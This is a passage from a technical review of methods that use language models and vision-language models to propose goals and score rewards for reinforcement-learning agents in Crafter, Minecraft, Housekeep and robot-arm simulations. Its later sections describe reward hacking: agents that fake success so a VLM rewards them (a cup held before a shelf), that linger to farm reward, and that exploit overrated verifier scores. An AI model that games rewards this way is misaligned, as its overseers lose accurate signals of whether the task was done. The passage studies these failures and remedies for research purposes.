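About two-thirds of the suggestions were good, and most of the impossible ones, such as building a house, also made sense. But senseless goals made up nearly a third of the goals that were rewarded, twice their share of the suggestions. Suggesting that the agent place lava does no harm, because it can never do so, but it can try to mine grass whenever it stands in front of some. This wasted practice does not show up in the count of achievements, which has no penalty for it.

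Six of the ten different good goals that earned the agent rewards were already in the prompt's worked examples, so the researchers had in effect proposed them. In a preliminary test, Du and colleagues used longer written instructions and a single example with two goals. Agents did about as well in pre-training, which suggests that ELLM doesn't depend on being shown most of the good goals, although the new instructions did tell the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft. However, the share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%, and 54.8% of rewarded goals were senseless. If agents perform about as well with much worse goals, the number of achievements is a poor measure of how good the goals are.

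Omissions are hard to notice by reading the suggestions. Codex's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, which an agent needs before it can mine stone, so ELLM gave no reward for a step that much of the game depends on.

Danijar Hafner, who designed Crafter, chose its achievements himself, and *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) describes them as "semantically meaningful milestones". They are reasonable for a game modelled on Minecraft, but nobody asked players what they would want an agent to learn. People have also written a great deal about Minecraft, so a language model is likely to make better suggestions for Crafter than for a setting people seldom describe.

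### Housekeep: a test against people's judgements

The other ELLM experiment comes closer to measuring human relevance. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) introduced its environment, a simulated house where a robot has to put misplaced objects back without instructions about where they belong. The correct places come from human judgments. Kant and colleagues recruited 372 participants through Amazon's crowdsourcing service, showed them an object and a room, and had them sort the room's surfaces and containers into places where the object belongs, places where it might lie before someone tidies up, and places where it is unlikely to be at all.

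The researchers collected ten answers for each pair of object and room, and counted a place as correct if more than half of the annotators chose it. For about 90% of the data, agreement was only "fair to moderate" on a standard scale that corrects for chance, even after the researchers excluded the two least consistent answers of every ten. Annotators disagreed most about items such as fruit, medicine and packaged food, which different households keep in different places.

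Du and colleagues used four rooms, each with five misplaced objects. They asked the language model a yes-or-no question about each possible placement, such as whether to store a vase in the sink, rather than asking it for ideas. A placement became a goal if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". The model rejected 87.6% to 94.0% of the wrong placements, depending on the room. It accepted 85.7% and 87.5% of the correct ones in two rooms, but only 50% and 66.7% in the other two.

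Most possible placements are wrong, so even a model with these figures can give the agent many wrong goals. Suppose a room offers 100 placements, of which 10 are correct. A model that accepts 87.5% of the correct placements and rejects 90.1% of the wrong ones, as in the second room, would accept about nine of each, so about half of the agent's goals would be mistakes. Some apparent mistakes may be reasonable, though. For instance, the model put a vase on the living-room table, which did not match the majority answer but which few people would mind.

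In three of the four rooms, ELLM agents put more objects in the correct places during pre-training than agents trained on novelty. ELLM did best in the two rooms where the language model had identified most of the correct placements, so better agreement with people seems to have produced more useful practice. After further training that rewarded correct placements, ELLM agents matched or beat the others. Four small rooms are not much evidence, but the measure is an early direct test of human relevance. It covers only part of the goal gap, because researchers had already chosen tidying as the task and the model only had to identify where objects belong.

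### OMNI: learnable and interesting

ELLM's prompt included what the agent could see but not which skills it had mastered, so the model might suggest goals that were far too hard or already mastered. OMNI also tracks the agent's learning progress, meaning how quickly its success rate on each task is changing. But learning progress, like novelty, can lead an agent to practice trivial variations, so OMNI also uses a language model to identify which tasks are interesting.

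For each task, a program keeps two running averages of the success rate, *p*recent and the slower *p*gradual, after adjusting for how often random actions succeed. Learning progress is

$$LP = \big|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\big|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1}$$

The function *f* gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% gives a score of about 0.19, while a rise from 80% to 90% gives about 0.015. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. The program then chooses tasks at random, giving more weight to those with high scores and multiplying the weight by 0.001 if the language model has labelled the task boring.

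To find the boring tasks, the program starts with the task the agent does best, such as "collect wood", and labels it interesting. It then prompts the language model to identify which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do this one. The model might label "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring. The program then moves on to the unlabelled task the agent does best, perhaps "place table", and repeats the process.

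The researchers tested this in Crafter, in the grid world BabyAI and in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. In Crafter, they took 15 achievements as the interesting tasks and added 90 boring repeats, such as collecting five pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. In the kitchen, the tasks came from GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, rather than a fixed list. It suggested tasks such as slicing a potato and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten training runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen.

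| Environment | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter and BabyAI results clearly show that filtering out boring tasks helped. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the methods used different training tasks. GPT-4 could suggest a task as simple as finding the coffee machine, while the alternatives drew on random combinations, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, so OMNI's advantage there may come largely from easier tasks.

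### Who decided what was interesting?

*OMNI* compares the language model with an "oracle" that follows the researchers' own list of interesting tasks for Crafter and BabyAI. Agents trained with the model did almost as well as agents trained with the oracle. The paper concludes that such models capture key aspects of what people find interesting, though it reports no test in which people rated the tasks.

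The main Crafter experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The prompt included examples in which collecting two or three pieces of wood was described as boring for an agent that can already collect wood, and the researchers had added exactly this kind of task as a distraction. A much simpler method did just as well by grouping task descriptions by the similarity of their vectors and skipping tasks in groups the agent had already covered. This suggests that judging whether a task was interesting in this experiment involved little more than checking that it wasn't a near-copy of an easier one.

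Better evidence comes from a harder version of the test, in which the researchers added combined goals such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". Here the language model clearly beat the simpler method. A combination looks new, but an agent that can already do both parts would learn little from it.

Another variation shows that a person's idea of an interesting task can differ from what an agent needs. The researchers added synonyms, so that "gather wood" appeared alongside "collect wood". The language model classified the synonyms as boring, as most people would, and the agent learned 307 tasks, compared with 389 with the oracle. The agent had no knowledge of English, so it had to learn each phrase separately. Once the researchers explained this in the prompt, the model classified the synonyms as interesting and the agent learned 393 tasks.

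In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the successor to OMNI, language models also write the code for new simulated environments and their rewards. Fifty participants judged whether trained agents had completed their tasks, and agreed with the system's own checks 72.7% of the time. A language model, rather than the participants, again judged whether the tasks were interesting, even in one of the measures the researchers used to evaluate the system.

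Comparisons with human judgements in other fields have had mixed results. Language models partly agree with people about which maths problems are interesting, but *A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that their ratings generally don't capture the diversity of human opinion. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), GPT-4o and people agreed about nearly all the images, mainly because both called almost every image interesting when asked directly. Such answers would do little to help an agent choose between thousands of tasks.

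OMNI also warns that if a system learns to produce tasks the model rates highly, it will probably find tasks that score well but interest no one, just as an agent exploits flaws in a reward. The paper suggests updating the model with human ratings during training, but does not test this.

### Goals from text, not images

In the main experiments, ELLM's and OMNI's language models received no images of the agent's surroundings. ELLM used descriptions generated from the simulator's internal data, and LiFT started from a list of nearby objects. An agent in a real kitchen would have no such list. Anything the description leaves out also cannot become a goal. For example, ELLM's descriptions of Crafter could not express that objects were in a row, so its agents could not have practised planting two saplings in a row.

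Du and colleagues moved towards using images by training a model to describe what had changed between two frames of Crafter. The model used CLIP's vectors for the frames, but it also received information from the game about nearby objects and the agent's inventory. They trained it on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. Rewards based on its descriptions missed 11% of achievements on average. They missed chopping grass every time, because people had described the sapling the agent collected instead of the chopping.

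False positives were the larger problem. An agent that chopped a tree was also likely to receive the reward for chopping grass, because the two descriptions share a word. Even so, ELLM agents trained on these rewards performed fairly well, though less well than with perfect descriptions. The result comes from three training runs in a game where most mistakes did little harm.

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the language model to judge goals as well as propose them. "Autotelic" agents are agents that set their own goals. After each episode, the model reads a text record of what the agent did and decides which goals the agent met. It also describes anything else the agent achieved, which can become a new goal. No one has to write a success check for each goal, so the agent can pursue almost any goal that fits into a sentence. But if the model misreads the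 record, the agent is rewarded for a goal it didn't meet, and no game code corrects the mistake.

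## 2023: Pre-training on proposed goals and model-given rewards

ELLM and OMNI used language models to choose goals but relied mostly on program code to check whether the agent reached them. The CLIP rewards needed no such code, but people chose the goals. In 2023, LAMP and LiFT used models for both goals and rewards. In LAMP, a simulated robot arm practises instructions written with ChatGPT's help, and a VLM trained on video scores its attempts. LiFT does much the same in Minecraft with other models. Training an agent this way can produce a goal gap and a reward gap together, and no program checks for either.

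### Why pre-training might tolerate a bad reward

LAMP (Language Reward Modulated Pretraining) applies the idea that VLM scores too noisy to define a task may still be good enough for pre-training, which Adeniji and colleagues call the "lower-stakes" stage of training.

Pre-training needs a wide range of behaviour with little human work. A VLM suits this because every new sentence gives a new reward function. The practised behaviour also doesn't have to solve any later task outright, because training with a correct task reward follows.

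How well pre-training on a noisy VLM reward works depends on the kind of error. Suppose a VLM gives a high score for "lift the mug" whenever the gripper covers the mug in the image. The resulting policy can't lift mugs, but the arm has learned to reach one, and a correct reward can teach it the rest. If the VLM instead scores an empty table highest, the arm learns to push everything onto the floor, and it may then learn to lift mugs more slowly than an untrained arm. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a noisy reward helps.

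The argument also assumes that someone will supply the correct reward. The researchers wrote one by hand for each task in LAMP's tests, so the method could at best reduce how much practice a new task takes.

### Instructions from ChatGPT and scores from R3M

Adeniji and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 40 variations on "an interesting task for a person to do in a home or kitchen scenario". The tasks had to be easy and take no more than about a minute. The examples in the prompt were reaching for a mug, opening a microwave, wiping a table and watering flowers. ChatGPT also supplied synonyms for the objects, so that a bag could appear as a satchel or a tote.

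The researchers used little of this household variety to train the robot. People had already chosen the goal of picking up objects, and ChatGPT varied its wording. The researchers filtered ChatGPT's output for relevant verbs, and the 40 sentence patterns used in the main experiments all describe someone picking up or holding an object: "Pick up the [NOUN]", "The [NOUN] is hoisted up by hand", "The arm lifts the [NOUN]". In the training command published with their code, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) name the task as picking up objects and list eleven kinds, including bowls, knives, mugs and telephones.

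One practice episode runs as follows:

1. The simulator puts three objects on a table and usually covers the table, walls and floor with textures cut from real videos, so that the arm doesn't come to depend on one background.
2. A program picks a sentence pattern at random and fills in a synonym for one of the objects.
3. The arm acts, with the sentence as an extra input to its policy.
4. After the episode, a VLM called R3M scores every image against the sentence, and the learning algorithm adds a novelty bonus from Plan2Explore.

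R3M learned from Ego4D, a large collection of videos that people filmed from their own point of view, with written descriptions. R3M takes the first image of the episode, the current image and the sentence, and a small network, *G*, estimates how well the sentence explains what has happened in between:

$$r^{\text{VLM}}_i = G\big(F(o_1),\, F(o_i),\, L(x)\big)$$

*F* and *L* are the image and text encoders, *o*₁ and *oᵢ* are the first and current images, and *x* is the instruction. R3M was trained to make the score rise over the course of a video and to score the right description higher than a wrong one. Adeniji and colleagues chose this score because it reflects progress, and found that it followed expert demonstrations better than the two alternatives they tried.

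The reward the arm maximises is a weighted sum:

$$r_i = \alpha\, r^{\text{P2E}}_i + (1-\alpha)\, r^{\text{VLM}}_i, \qquad \alpha = 0.9$$

where *r*ᴾ²ᴱ is Plan2Explore's bonus. With nine-tenths of the weight on novelty, the VLM mostly decides between actions that are about equally new. Suppose that waving the arm in an unfamiliar way has a novelty of 0.60 and a VLM score of 0.1, and that lifting a mug has a novelty of 0.55 and a VLM score of 0.8. Waving earns 0.54 + 0.01 = 0.55 and lifting earns 0.495 + 0.08 = 0.575, so the arm prefers to lift the mug. If waving had a novelty of 0.70, it would win. (The weights alone don't fix the balance in practice, which also depends on how much each score varies.)

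### What the practice was worth

After pre-training, the researchers gave the arm an instruction that roughly described a test task and trained it further on that task's hand-written reward. The test tasks came from RLBench and included picking up a cup, taking the lid off a saucepan, pushing a button, closing a microwave and turning a tap. The arm hadn't practised on any of these scenes. It could not rotate its gripper, so the researchers chose only tasks that didn't require rotation.

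LAMP agents learned faster than agents trained from scratch on every task. Against agents pre-trained with Plan2Explore alone, they were sometimes better and sometimes about equal. The paper shows these results as learning curves averaged over three training runs and gives no success rates, so the size of the advantage is hard to quantify. Three runs are also few for comparing two methods that often perform similarly.

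In a later workshop version of the paper, Adeniji and colleagues report 60 to 72 hours of pre-training, and 16 to 19 hours of further training for each task. If pre-training halved the time for each task, it would save time overall only after seven or eight tasks.

Agents trained on VLM scores alone learned later tasks about as quickly as agents trained on novelty alone. Agents trained on a mixture of the two did best, most clearly on the saucepan lid task. Replacing R3M with a version of Cui and colleagues' change-based CLIP reward gave similar results. The researchers take this as a sign that LAMP is robust to the choice of VLM, but it could equally mean that later learning speed doesn't depend much on how good the VLM's scores are.

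The wording of the instruction affected how well the arm learned to put a telephone on its base. The researchers wrote nine alternatives and, for each run, kept the wording that earned the most true reward before any further training. The arm then learned better than with the original wording. Its policy therefore behaved differently when given different sentences, but the researchers needed the true reward to choose which one to use.

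### The Shakespeare comparison

Adeniji and colleagues took the lines for their Shakespeare control from the opening of *Hamlet*. R3M might therefore score an arm above a table of crockery against "Tush, tush, 'twill not appear," even though the later task was to pick up a cup.

Agents pre-trained with text from *Hamlet* as instructions performed about as well as the others only when there was no novelty bonus. The bonus helped agents given relevant instructions but made the *Hamlet* agents much worse.

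Lines from *Hamlet* worked so well without the bonus that the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that useful goals make useful practice. One possible explanation is that R3M's score tends to rise as a scene changes, whatever the sentence, because R3M was trained to give rising scores during a video. An arm that maximised the score for a line of *Hamlet* might then learn to move objects about. Another possibility, which Adeniji and colleagues raise for LAMP in general, is that practising for many different rewards teaches the network to adapt quickly to a new one. Either way, some of the benefit of LAMP's pre-training does not depend on the meaning of the goals.

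The researchers suggest that relevance mattered with the bonus because the bonus makes the arm try a wider range of things, so it matters more that the VLM's score favours the useful ones. This fits the weights. If novelty supplies most of the reward and the VLM's score decides between equally new actions, a meaningless sentence makes that choice arbitrary. The suggestion doesn't obviously explain why *Hamlet* with the bonus did so much worse than *Hamlet* without it, and the paper doesn't discuss how these arms compared with arms trained on the bonus alone.

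The arms trained on *Hamlet* were also at a disadvantage because the instruction they received at test time was presumably unlike any they had practised with. That can't be the whole explanation, because they did well with the same disadvantage when trained without the bonus.

So the content of the goals did matter in LAMP's main setup. But the test was to pick up a cup, and the relevant instructions were 40 ways of saying "pick up". The comparison therefore shows that it helps to practise something very close to the test, not that it helps to practise household tasks that a language model proposes as worthwhile.

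Comparing kinds of sensible instruction might have shown more. On the same cup task, the researchers tried verbs they classed as irrelevant and nouns that didn't match the objects on the table, and found only modest differences. But the "irrelevant" verbs included "seized", "clutched", "gripped" and "firmly grasped", as well as truly different verbs such as "folded" and "rinsed". The printed example of random nouns for a bag includes "lunch bag" and "travel bag". The lists overlap so much that small differences were to be expected.

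*Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models* (2024) cites LAMP for the claim that noisy VLM rewards have proved useful in pre-training. That claim is fair, but the *Hamlet* runs do not show how much of the usefulness came from the VLM's understanding of the instructions.

### A later test of the same mixture

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, give better evidence that a VLM's judgement and a novelty bonus work well together. Their method has no instructions. An agent first explores with Plan2Explore, and GPT-4 looks at pairs of the collected images and says which is more interesting. The researchers train a network to predict these preferences as a score, and the agent then maximises

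$$r = r^{\text{sem}} + \beta\, r^{\text{dis}}$$

where *r*ˢᵉᵐ is the predicted interest, *r*ᵈⁱˢ is Plan2Explore's bonus, and the weight β rises once the agent reaches a state that is interesting by its own recent standards. The agent thus goes somewhere promising and then tries new things there.

In MiniHack, a simple dungeon game, one task was to find a key and open a chest with it. Agents that maximised interest alone often carried the key to the chest and then stayed beside it, because standing there with the key scored highly at every step, while opening the chest ended the episode. Agents that also received the novelty bonus opened the chest far more often. In ten training runs on each of two tasks, they later learned faster than agents trained from scratch or pre-trained with Plan2Explore. Pre-training with Plan2Explore did not consistently beat starting from scratch.

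LAMP's arm did reasonably well on VLM scores alone, whereas these agents got stuck. One reason may be that its instruction changed each episode, so no single pose could keep earning the highest score. The comparison is loose because the games, models and measures all differ.

SENSEI can't be directed toward a particular goal, because its score expresses only a general preference. Sancaktar and colleagues also normally wrote a short description of the environment for GPT-4's prompt. In a simulated environment with a desk, drawers, buttons and blocks, they had GPT-4 write the description from an image instead, and the robot handled the objects about as often.

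### LiFT: one model proposes and another scores

Nam and colleagues imagine a robot arriving at a hospital whose staff show it which jobs matter and tell it how well it is doing them. LiFT, short for Learning with Foundation Models as Teachers, replaces the staff with two pretrained models. Training in Minecraft went as follows:

1. The researchers prepared eight set-ups, such as a cow ahead of the agent and a bucket in its hand, and placed each in five different worlds. This gave 40 starting states.
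2. In each state a program scanned the space in front of the agent and listed the blocks, the creatures and the item in the agent's hand.
3. Vicuna-13B, an open-source chatbot, read the list and proposed one task in fewer than five words.
4. The agent attempted the task for up to 200 steps while MineCLIP, the model trained on players' narrated videos, compared its last 16 frames with the proposal.
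5. The policy was updated after one attempt at each of the 40 tasks. The researchers repeated this 300 times, for 12,000 attempts in all.

Vicuna made its proposals once, before training began, so they never responded to what the agent had learned.

The raw reward, *r*ₜ, is the cosine similarity between MineCLIP's vectors for the clip and for the instruction. This score jumped about as the view changed, so Nam and colleagues processed it in two steps, following an earlier Minecraft method:

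$$\tilde r_t = a \cdot \max\big(0,\; \text{avg}(r_{t-W:t}) - b\big)$$

$$\hat r_t = \tilde r_t \text{ if } \tilde r_t > \max(\tilde r_{:t-1}), \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The first step averages the score over the last *W* = 50 timesteps, subtracts a baseline *b* and scales the difference by *a*. The second rewards the agent only when the result is higher than at any earlier timestep. The paper sets *a* to 0.005 and *b* to 21. Because a cosine never exceeds 1, a baseline of 21 implies that the program first multiplied the similarity by some constant, probably about 100, as CLIP-style models do internally.

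Suppose the averaged score goes through 20, 23, 22 and 25. The processed values are 0, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.020, and the agent receives 0, 0.010, 0 and 0.020. It receives no reward for the 22 because it has already reached 23. This stops an agent from collecting reward indefinitely by standing and staring at a cow, which was the problem with the Nether portal. However, each new record gives the whole processed value, not only the increase. Reaching 25 by way of 22, 23 and 24 gives 0.050 in total, while reaching it in one step gives 0.020, so the rule favours a gradual approach.

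The agent's policy started as VPT, a network that other researchers had trained to imitate people playing Minecraft in online videos. Nam and colleagues froze VPT, inserted small layers that take the instruction as input, and trained only those layers and the part that predicts future reward. They also penalised the policy for moving too far from VPT's behaviour.

### LiFT's results and ablations

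After training, the agents attempted one test task in each of the eight set-ups, in new worlds. They received the researchers' wording of the task and no further training. The figures are average success rates, with standard errors over three training runs.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| LiFT | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| LiFT with human-written tasks | 0.49 ± 0.02 |
| VPT, the starting policy | 0.19 ± 0.01 |
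| APT using MineCLIP's image vectors | 0.16 ± 0.01 |
| APT | 0.14 ± 0.02 |

Both APT agents also started from VPT and performed slightly worse than it after training. They wandered over a wide area or looked at one thing after another. APT with MineCLIP is a useful control because it used the same VLM as LiFT but ignored the text, using the model only to measure how different two situations are. MineCLIP's visual features alone did not improve on VPT, so LiFT's gain seems to come from matching behaviour to an instruction.

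Nam and colleagues then tested LiFT with parts removed or changed. These runs lasted 100 rounds instead of 300, so the full method scores lower here.

| Version, after 100 rounds | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.42 ± 0.01 |
| Reward compared with other instructions (softmax) | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
| Without the averaging and record rule | 0.33 ± 0.02 |
| Without VPT as the starting policy | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

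The most important result is that a randomly initialised policy learned nothing that the tests could detect from the combination of proposed goals and VLM rewards. Nam and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of learning Minecraft from scratch, but they also suspect that the reward is too sparse or imprecise to guide an untrained agent. LiFT trains without human supervision of tasks or rewards, as intended, but in these experiments it worked only when it started from a policy that imitated human behaviour.

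The softmax version resembles the reward in *MineDojo* and uses the other instructions in the same training batch as the alternatives. Several of the 40 proposals were near-duplicates, such as "kill a spider" and "kill spider", so an agent fighting a spider could lose reward because another instruction described its behavior equally well. That may be why the softmax version did worse, and the researchers say the alternatives would need more careful design.

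MineCLIP's scores were also imprecise about when a task was done. In recorded demonstrations that Nam and colleagues label as fighting a zombie and crafting planks, the score was generally high while the player did something related, but it often failed to peak when the player succeeded. In one of the two, most of the reward was for only part of the task. Nam and colleagues suspect this is because players in the training videos often describe an action well after performing it. MineCLIP's training also never marked the moment of success.

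### The near-tie with human-written tasks

Vicuna's proposals cast doubt on whether it chose goals as well as people did, despite the near-equal scores of 0.50 and 0.49. Nam and colleagues print a sample of 40 proposals, five for each set-up. Only 18 match the test that people wrote for the same set-up, even on a generous reading that counts "milk entities" as milking a cow and "hunt an animal" as killing one.

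| Test task in the set-up | Matching proposals, of 5 | Examples of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 2 | "water the flower" |
| Shear a sheep | 4 | "cut grass" |
| Hunt a chicken | 0 | "drink water", "observe" |
| Collect logs | 0 | "collect dirt", "chase a pig" |
| Kill a cow | 3 | "harvest plant" |
| Kill a sheep | 1 | "herd animals", "shear a sheep" |
| Kill a spider | 4 | no proposal at all |
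| Kill a zombie | 4 | "Harvest grass" |

Whether a proposal matched depended largely on the scan. The scan listed no creature in 14 of the 40 states, and none of the proposals for those states matched. When it listed a creature, 18 of 26 proposals matched. In the log-collecting set-up, Vicuna never proposed collecting wood, even though wood was on the list every time and is among the first things most Minecraft players gather.

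Fewer than half of the sampled proposals were on target, yet the agent did as well as one that practised every test task in the test's own words. If the sample is typical of the training runs, the average success rate was not very sensitive to the choice of goals. One possible reason is that five of the eight tests require the agent to kill a creature while already holding a diamond sword. An agent that had learned to walk up to whatever was in front of it and hit it could pass all five, whichever instruction it had practised. Nam and colleagues also show an agent collecting logs, which no proposal in the sample mentions. That skill may have come from VPT, or from learning to hit things in general.

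The paper doesn't give success rates for each task, which would help to settle this, and the ablations don't include a run with meaningless instructions like LAMP's lines from *Hamlet*. If such a run also scored about 0.5, the goals would have contributed little. If it fell to VPT's 0.19, the improvement would have depended on some link between words and behaviour, even if the words were often wrong.

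The prepared scenes limit the conclusion further. During training, the researchers placed a likely target five to eight blocks ahead of the agent. The prompt listed the agent's tool and any creatures the scan had found, and told Vicuna to prioritize using the tool on the creatures. With a cow and a bucket on the list, there is very little left to choose. In an ordinary Minecraft world, an agent would start empty-handed among hills, caves and dozens of materials, with no hint about which of them mattered. Vicuna's ten proposals for empty-handed agents give some idea of what it would suggest there. They included "explore" twice, "observe" and "walk towards nearest object".

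### Where human priorities entered

In both systems people made most of the decisions about what was worth practising before any model proposed a goal.

| Decision | LAMP | LiFT |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could act on | Eleven kinds of object, three on the table at a time | Eight set-ups, most with a creature ahead and a tool in hand |
| Which tasks the proposer could suggest | Picking up or holding, after the researchers filtered the verbs | One "interesting" task, if possible using the tool on the creature |
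| What the VLM had learned from | Described videos of people's daily activities | Minecraft players' narrated videos |
| How the agent behaved at the start | Untrained | VPT, which imitates human players |
| What corrected the practice afterwards | A hand-written reward for each test | Nothing |

The last row shows the biggest difference between the two. LiFT tested its agents straight after practice, so they kept any behaviour that MineCLIP had rewarded by mistake. VPT and the penalty for departing from it may have limited the damage by keeping the agents close to human behaviour.

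Small choices in a prompt can also set priorities. LiFT's prompt contained one worked example, in which the agent holds a diamond sword and faces a horse. The preferred answer was to fight the horse, though many players would rather ride it, and the answers listed as less interesting were digging the ground, watering a flower and growing a plant. In the printed sample, the agent held a sword in 20 of the 40 states, and in 13 of those Vicuna proposed attacking an animal or a monster. The researchers had supplied the sword, the instruction to use it and the example. The sword and the instruction would have encouraged attacks anyway, so the effect of the example is hard to isolate.

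## 2024–2026: How agents exploit these rewards, and what has been tried against it

The number of bad habits an agent such as LiFT's learns from mistaken rewards depends both on how often the VLM is wrong and on how training changes the behaviour that the VLM scores.

### When most rewards go to failures

Suppose a robot arm practises putting a cup on a shelf and succeeds in 2% of episodes. A VLM gives each episode a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts 90% of the successes and, by mistake, 5% of the failures. Over 10,000 episodes, the rewards fall like this:

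| | Episodes | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 200 | 180 |
| Failures | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

Only 180 of the 670 rewarded episodes, about 27%, are real successes, although the VLM judged 94.9% of all episodes correctly. Failures outnumber successes 49 to 1, so most rewards go to failures even though the VLM misjudges only a small share of them.

This alone need not ruin training. If the VLM wrongly rewards failures at random, a policy with success rate *s* earns 0.05 + 0.85*s* per episode on average. Reward still rises with success, so the agent improves, though slowly. Once it succeeds half the time, about 95% of its rewards are for actual successes.

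But a VLM's errors usually follow a pattern. Suppose the 5% are the episodes in which the gripper holds the cup in front of the shelf, so that the cup appears to be on the shelf in the camera image. An agent that does this every time gets a reward in every episode, while an agent that really shelves the cup gets one in only 90%, so the trick is the best policy under this reward. Once the agent learns it, the VLM's accuracy on the agent's episodes falls from 95% to zero, even though the VLM hasn't changed.

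Searching harder for high scores has a similar effect even without training. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a fixed robot policy suggest *N* candidate actions, then used a verifier to pick the one with the highest score. The verifier was a physics simulator with deliberately added errors. Across 60 simulated test cases, the scores of the chosen actions moved further from the correct scores as *N* grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an action that the verifier overrates. Correcting the verifier's scores, or adding some randomness to the choice among high-scoring actions, helped in some settings. The experiment didn't use a VLM, so it doesn't show how often VLMs make such errors.

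### False positives against false negatives

The most detailed study of such errors is *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024). They used Crafter, Minigrid (a grid world where the agent had to visit objects in the right order) and Montezuma's Revenge (an Atari game where it has to fetch a key before it can open a door). They split each task into written instructions and fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of expert play. The agent received the game's own reward plus the similarity between its behaviour and the current instruction. Once the similarity rewards for an instruction totalled 2.0, the program moved on to the next one, whether or not the agent had done what the instruction said.

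The scores below combine success rates over the parts of each task, and are comparable only within a column.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, latest frame only | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, recent behaviour | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

The CLIP reward did not help in any of the three games, and agents did clearly better without it in Minigrid and Crafter. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. To find out why, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of recordings and instructions and made them mismatch by playing recordings backwards, adding "do not" to instructions, swapping the order of two steps, or cutting one step out. CLIP still gave these pairs high scores, even though its training had included similar altered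 pairs as examples of mismatches.

The paper also warns that good accuracy on recordings does not prevent this. For Crafter, it reports a precision of 0.98, meaning that 98% of the rewards CLIP gave on test recordings were correct, yet the agents did badly. The warning is sound, but Crafter is a poor example of it. The agents had to follow a fixed list of instructions for reaching a diamond, which did not cover zombie attacks, and the researchers found that the list itself limited the agents' performance. The precision figure is also hard to reconcile with the reported F1 score, which combines precision with recall. At the reported recall, that F1 score would normally imply a precision of about 0.76.

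A more controlled experiment in Montezuma's Revenge replaced CLIP with a program that could read the agent's position and gave the rewards, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time. All four groups of agents below also received a novelty bonus. The learning score is higher when agents collect the game's reward earlier.

| Reward for following instructions | Learning score | Reached the exit |
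|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards for coming near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

In the last group, agents kept following the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it. Agents in the first group never received a reward for following an instruction, as if the judge had missed every success. They did far better than the agents that received false positives, and almost as well as those with correct rewards. Missed successes do less harm because the agent still has its other rewards to follow, while false positives draw it elsewhere.

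Huang and colleagues support this with a proof that treats the VLM reward as an estimate of future true reward. If the only true reward is 1 at the goal, a state *T* steps away is worth γᵀ. With γ at 0.95, a state 40 steps from the goal is worth 0.13. If the VLM wrongly marks an instruction as done, so that the goal seems ten steps away, the estimate is 0.60. When estimates are never too high, there is a known limit on how much they can worsen the agent's performance. When some are too high, the agent may seek out the overrated states and collect more overestimates there, and its performance may worsen by more than that limit. The proof therefore limits the harm from underestimates but not from overestimates, and it does not show that every false positive does more harm than every false negative.

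In both the proof and the experiments, the agent also receives a true reward, which it doesn't get in pre-training. If the judge missed every success in pre-training, the agent would have only its novelty bonus or no reward, so false negatives probably do more harm there than in these experiments.

### Rewarding less often

The remedy in the same paper, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), makes the reward stricter in three ways. The similarity must pass a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 90% of known correct examples pass. The agent is paid once per instruction instead of at every step. And an instruction that seems fulfilled all the time pays less:

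$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\,p(l \mid \tau) \ge \hat q\,] - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

Here *p*(*l* | τ) is the VLM's similarity score for instruction *l* and the agent's recent behaviour τ, *q̂* is the threshold, and the bracket is 1 if the score reaches *q̂* and 0 otherwise. The term *p*(*l*) is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the instruction passed. If "climb the ladder" passed at 60% of steps, the agent was probably not on a ladder for most of them, and the reward falls to 0.4. The reward for an instruction that passed at 5% of steps is 0.95.

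With the version of CLIP that sees only the latest frame, BiMI raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the Montezuma score from 0.142 to 0.162. Adding the novelty bonus raised them to 57.7 and 0.267. The novelty bonus alone scored 55.5 in Minigrid and 0.174 in Montezuma, so combining it with BiMI helped substantially in Montezuma but only slightly in Minigrid. In Crafter, BiMI lowered the score from 9.4 to 7.95. Agents there have to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the formula reduces the reward for frequent events, as it would for a household robot that washed the dishes after every meal.

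### Exploits in more recent systems

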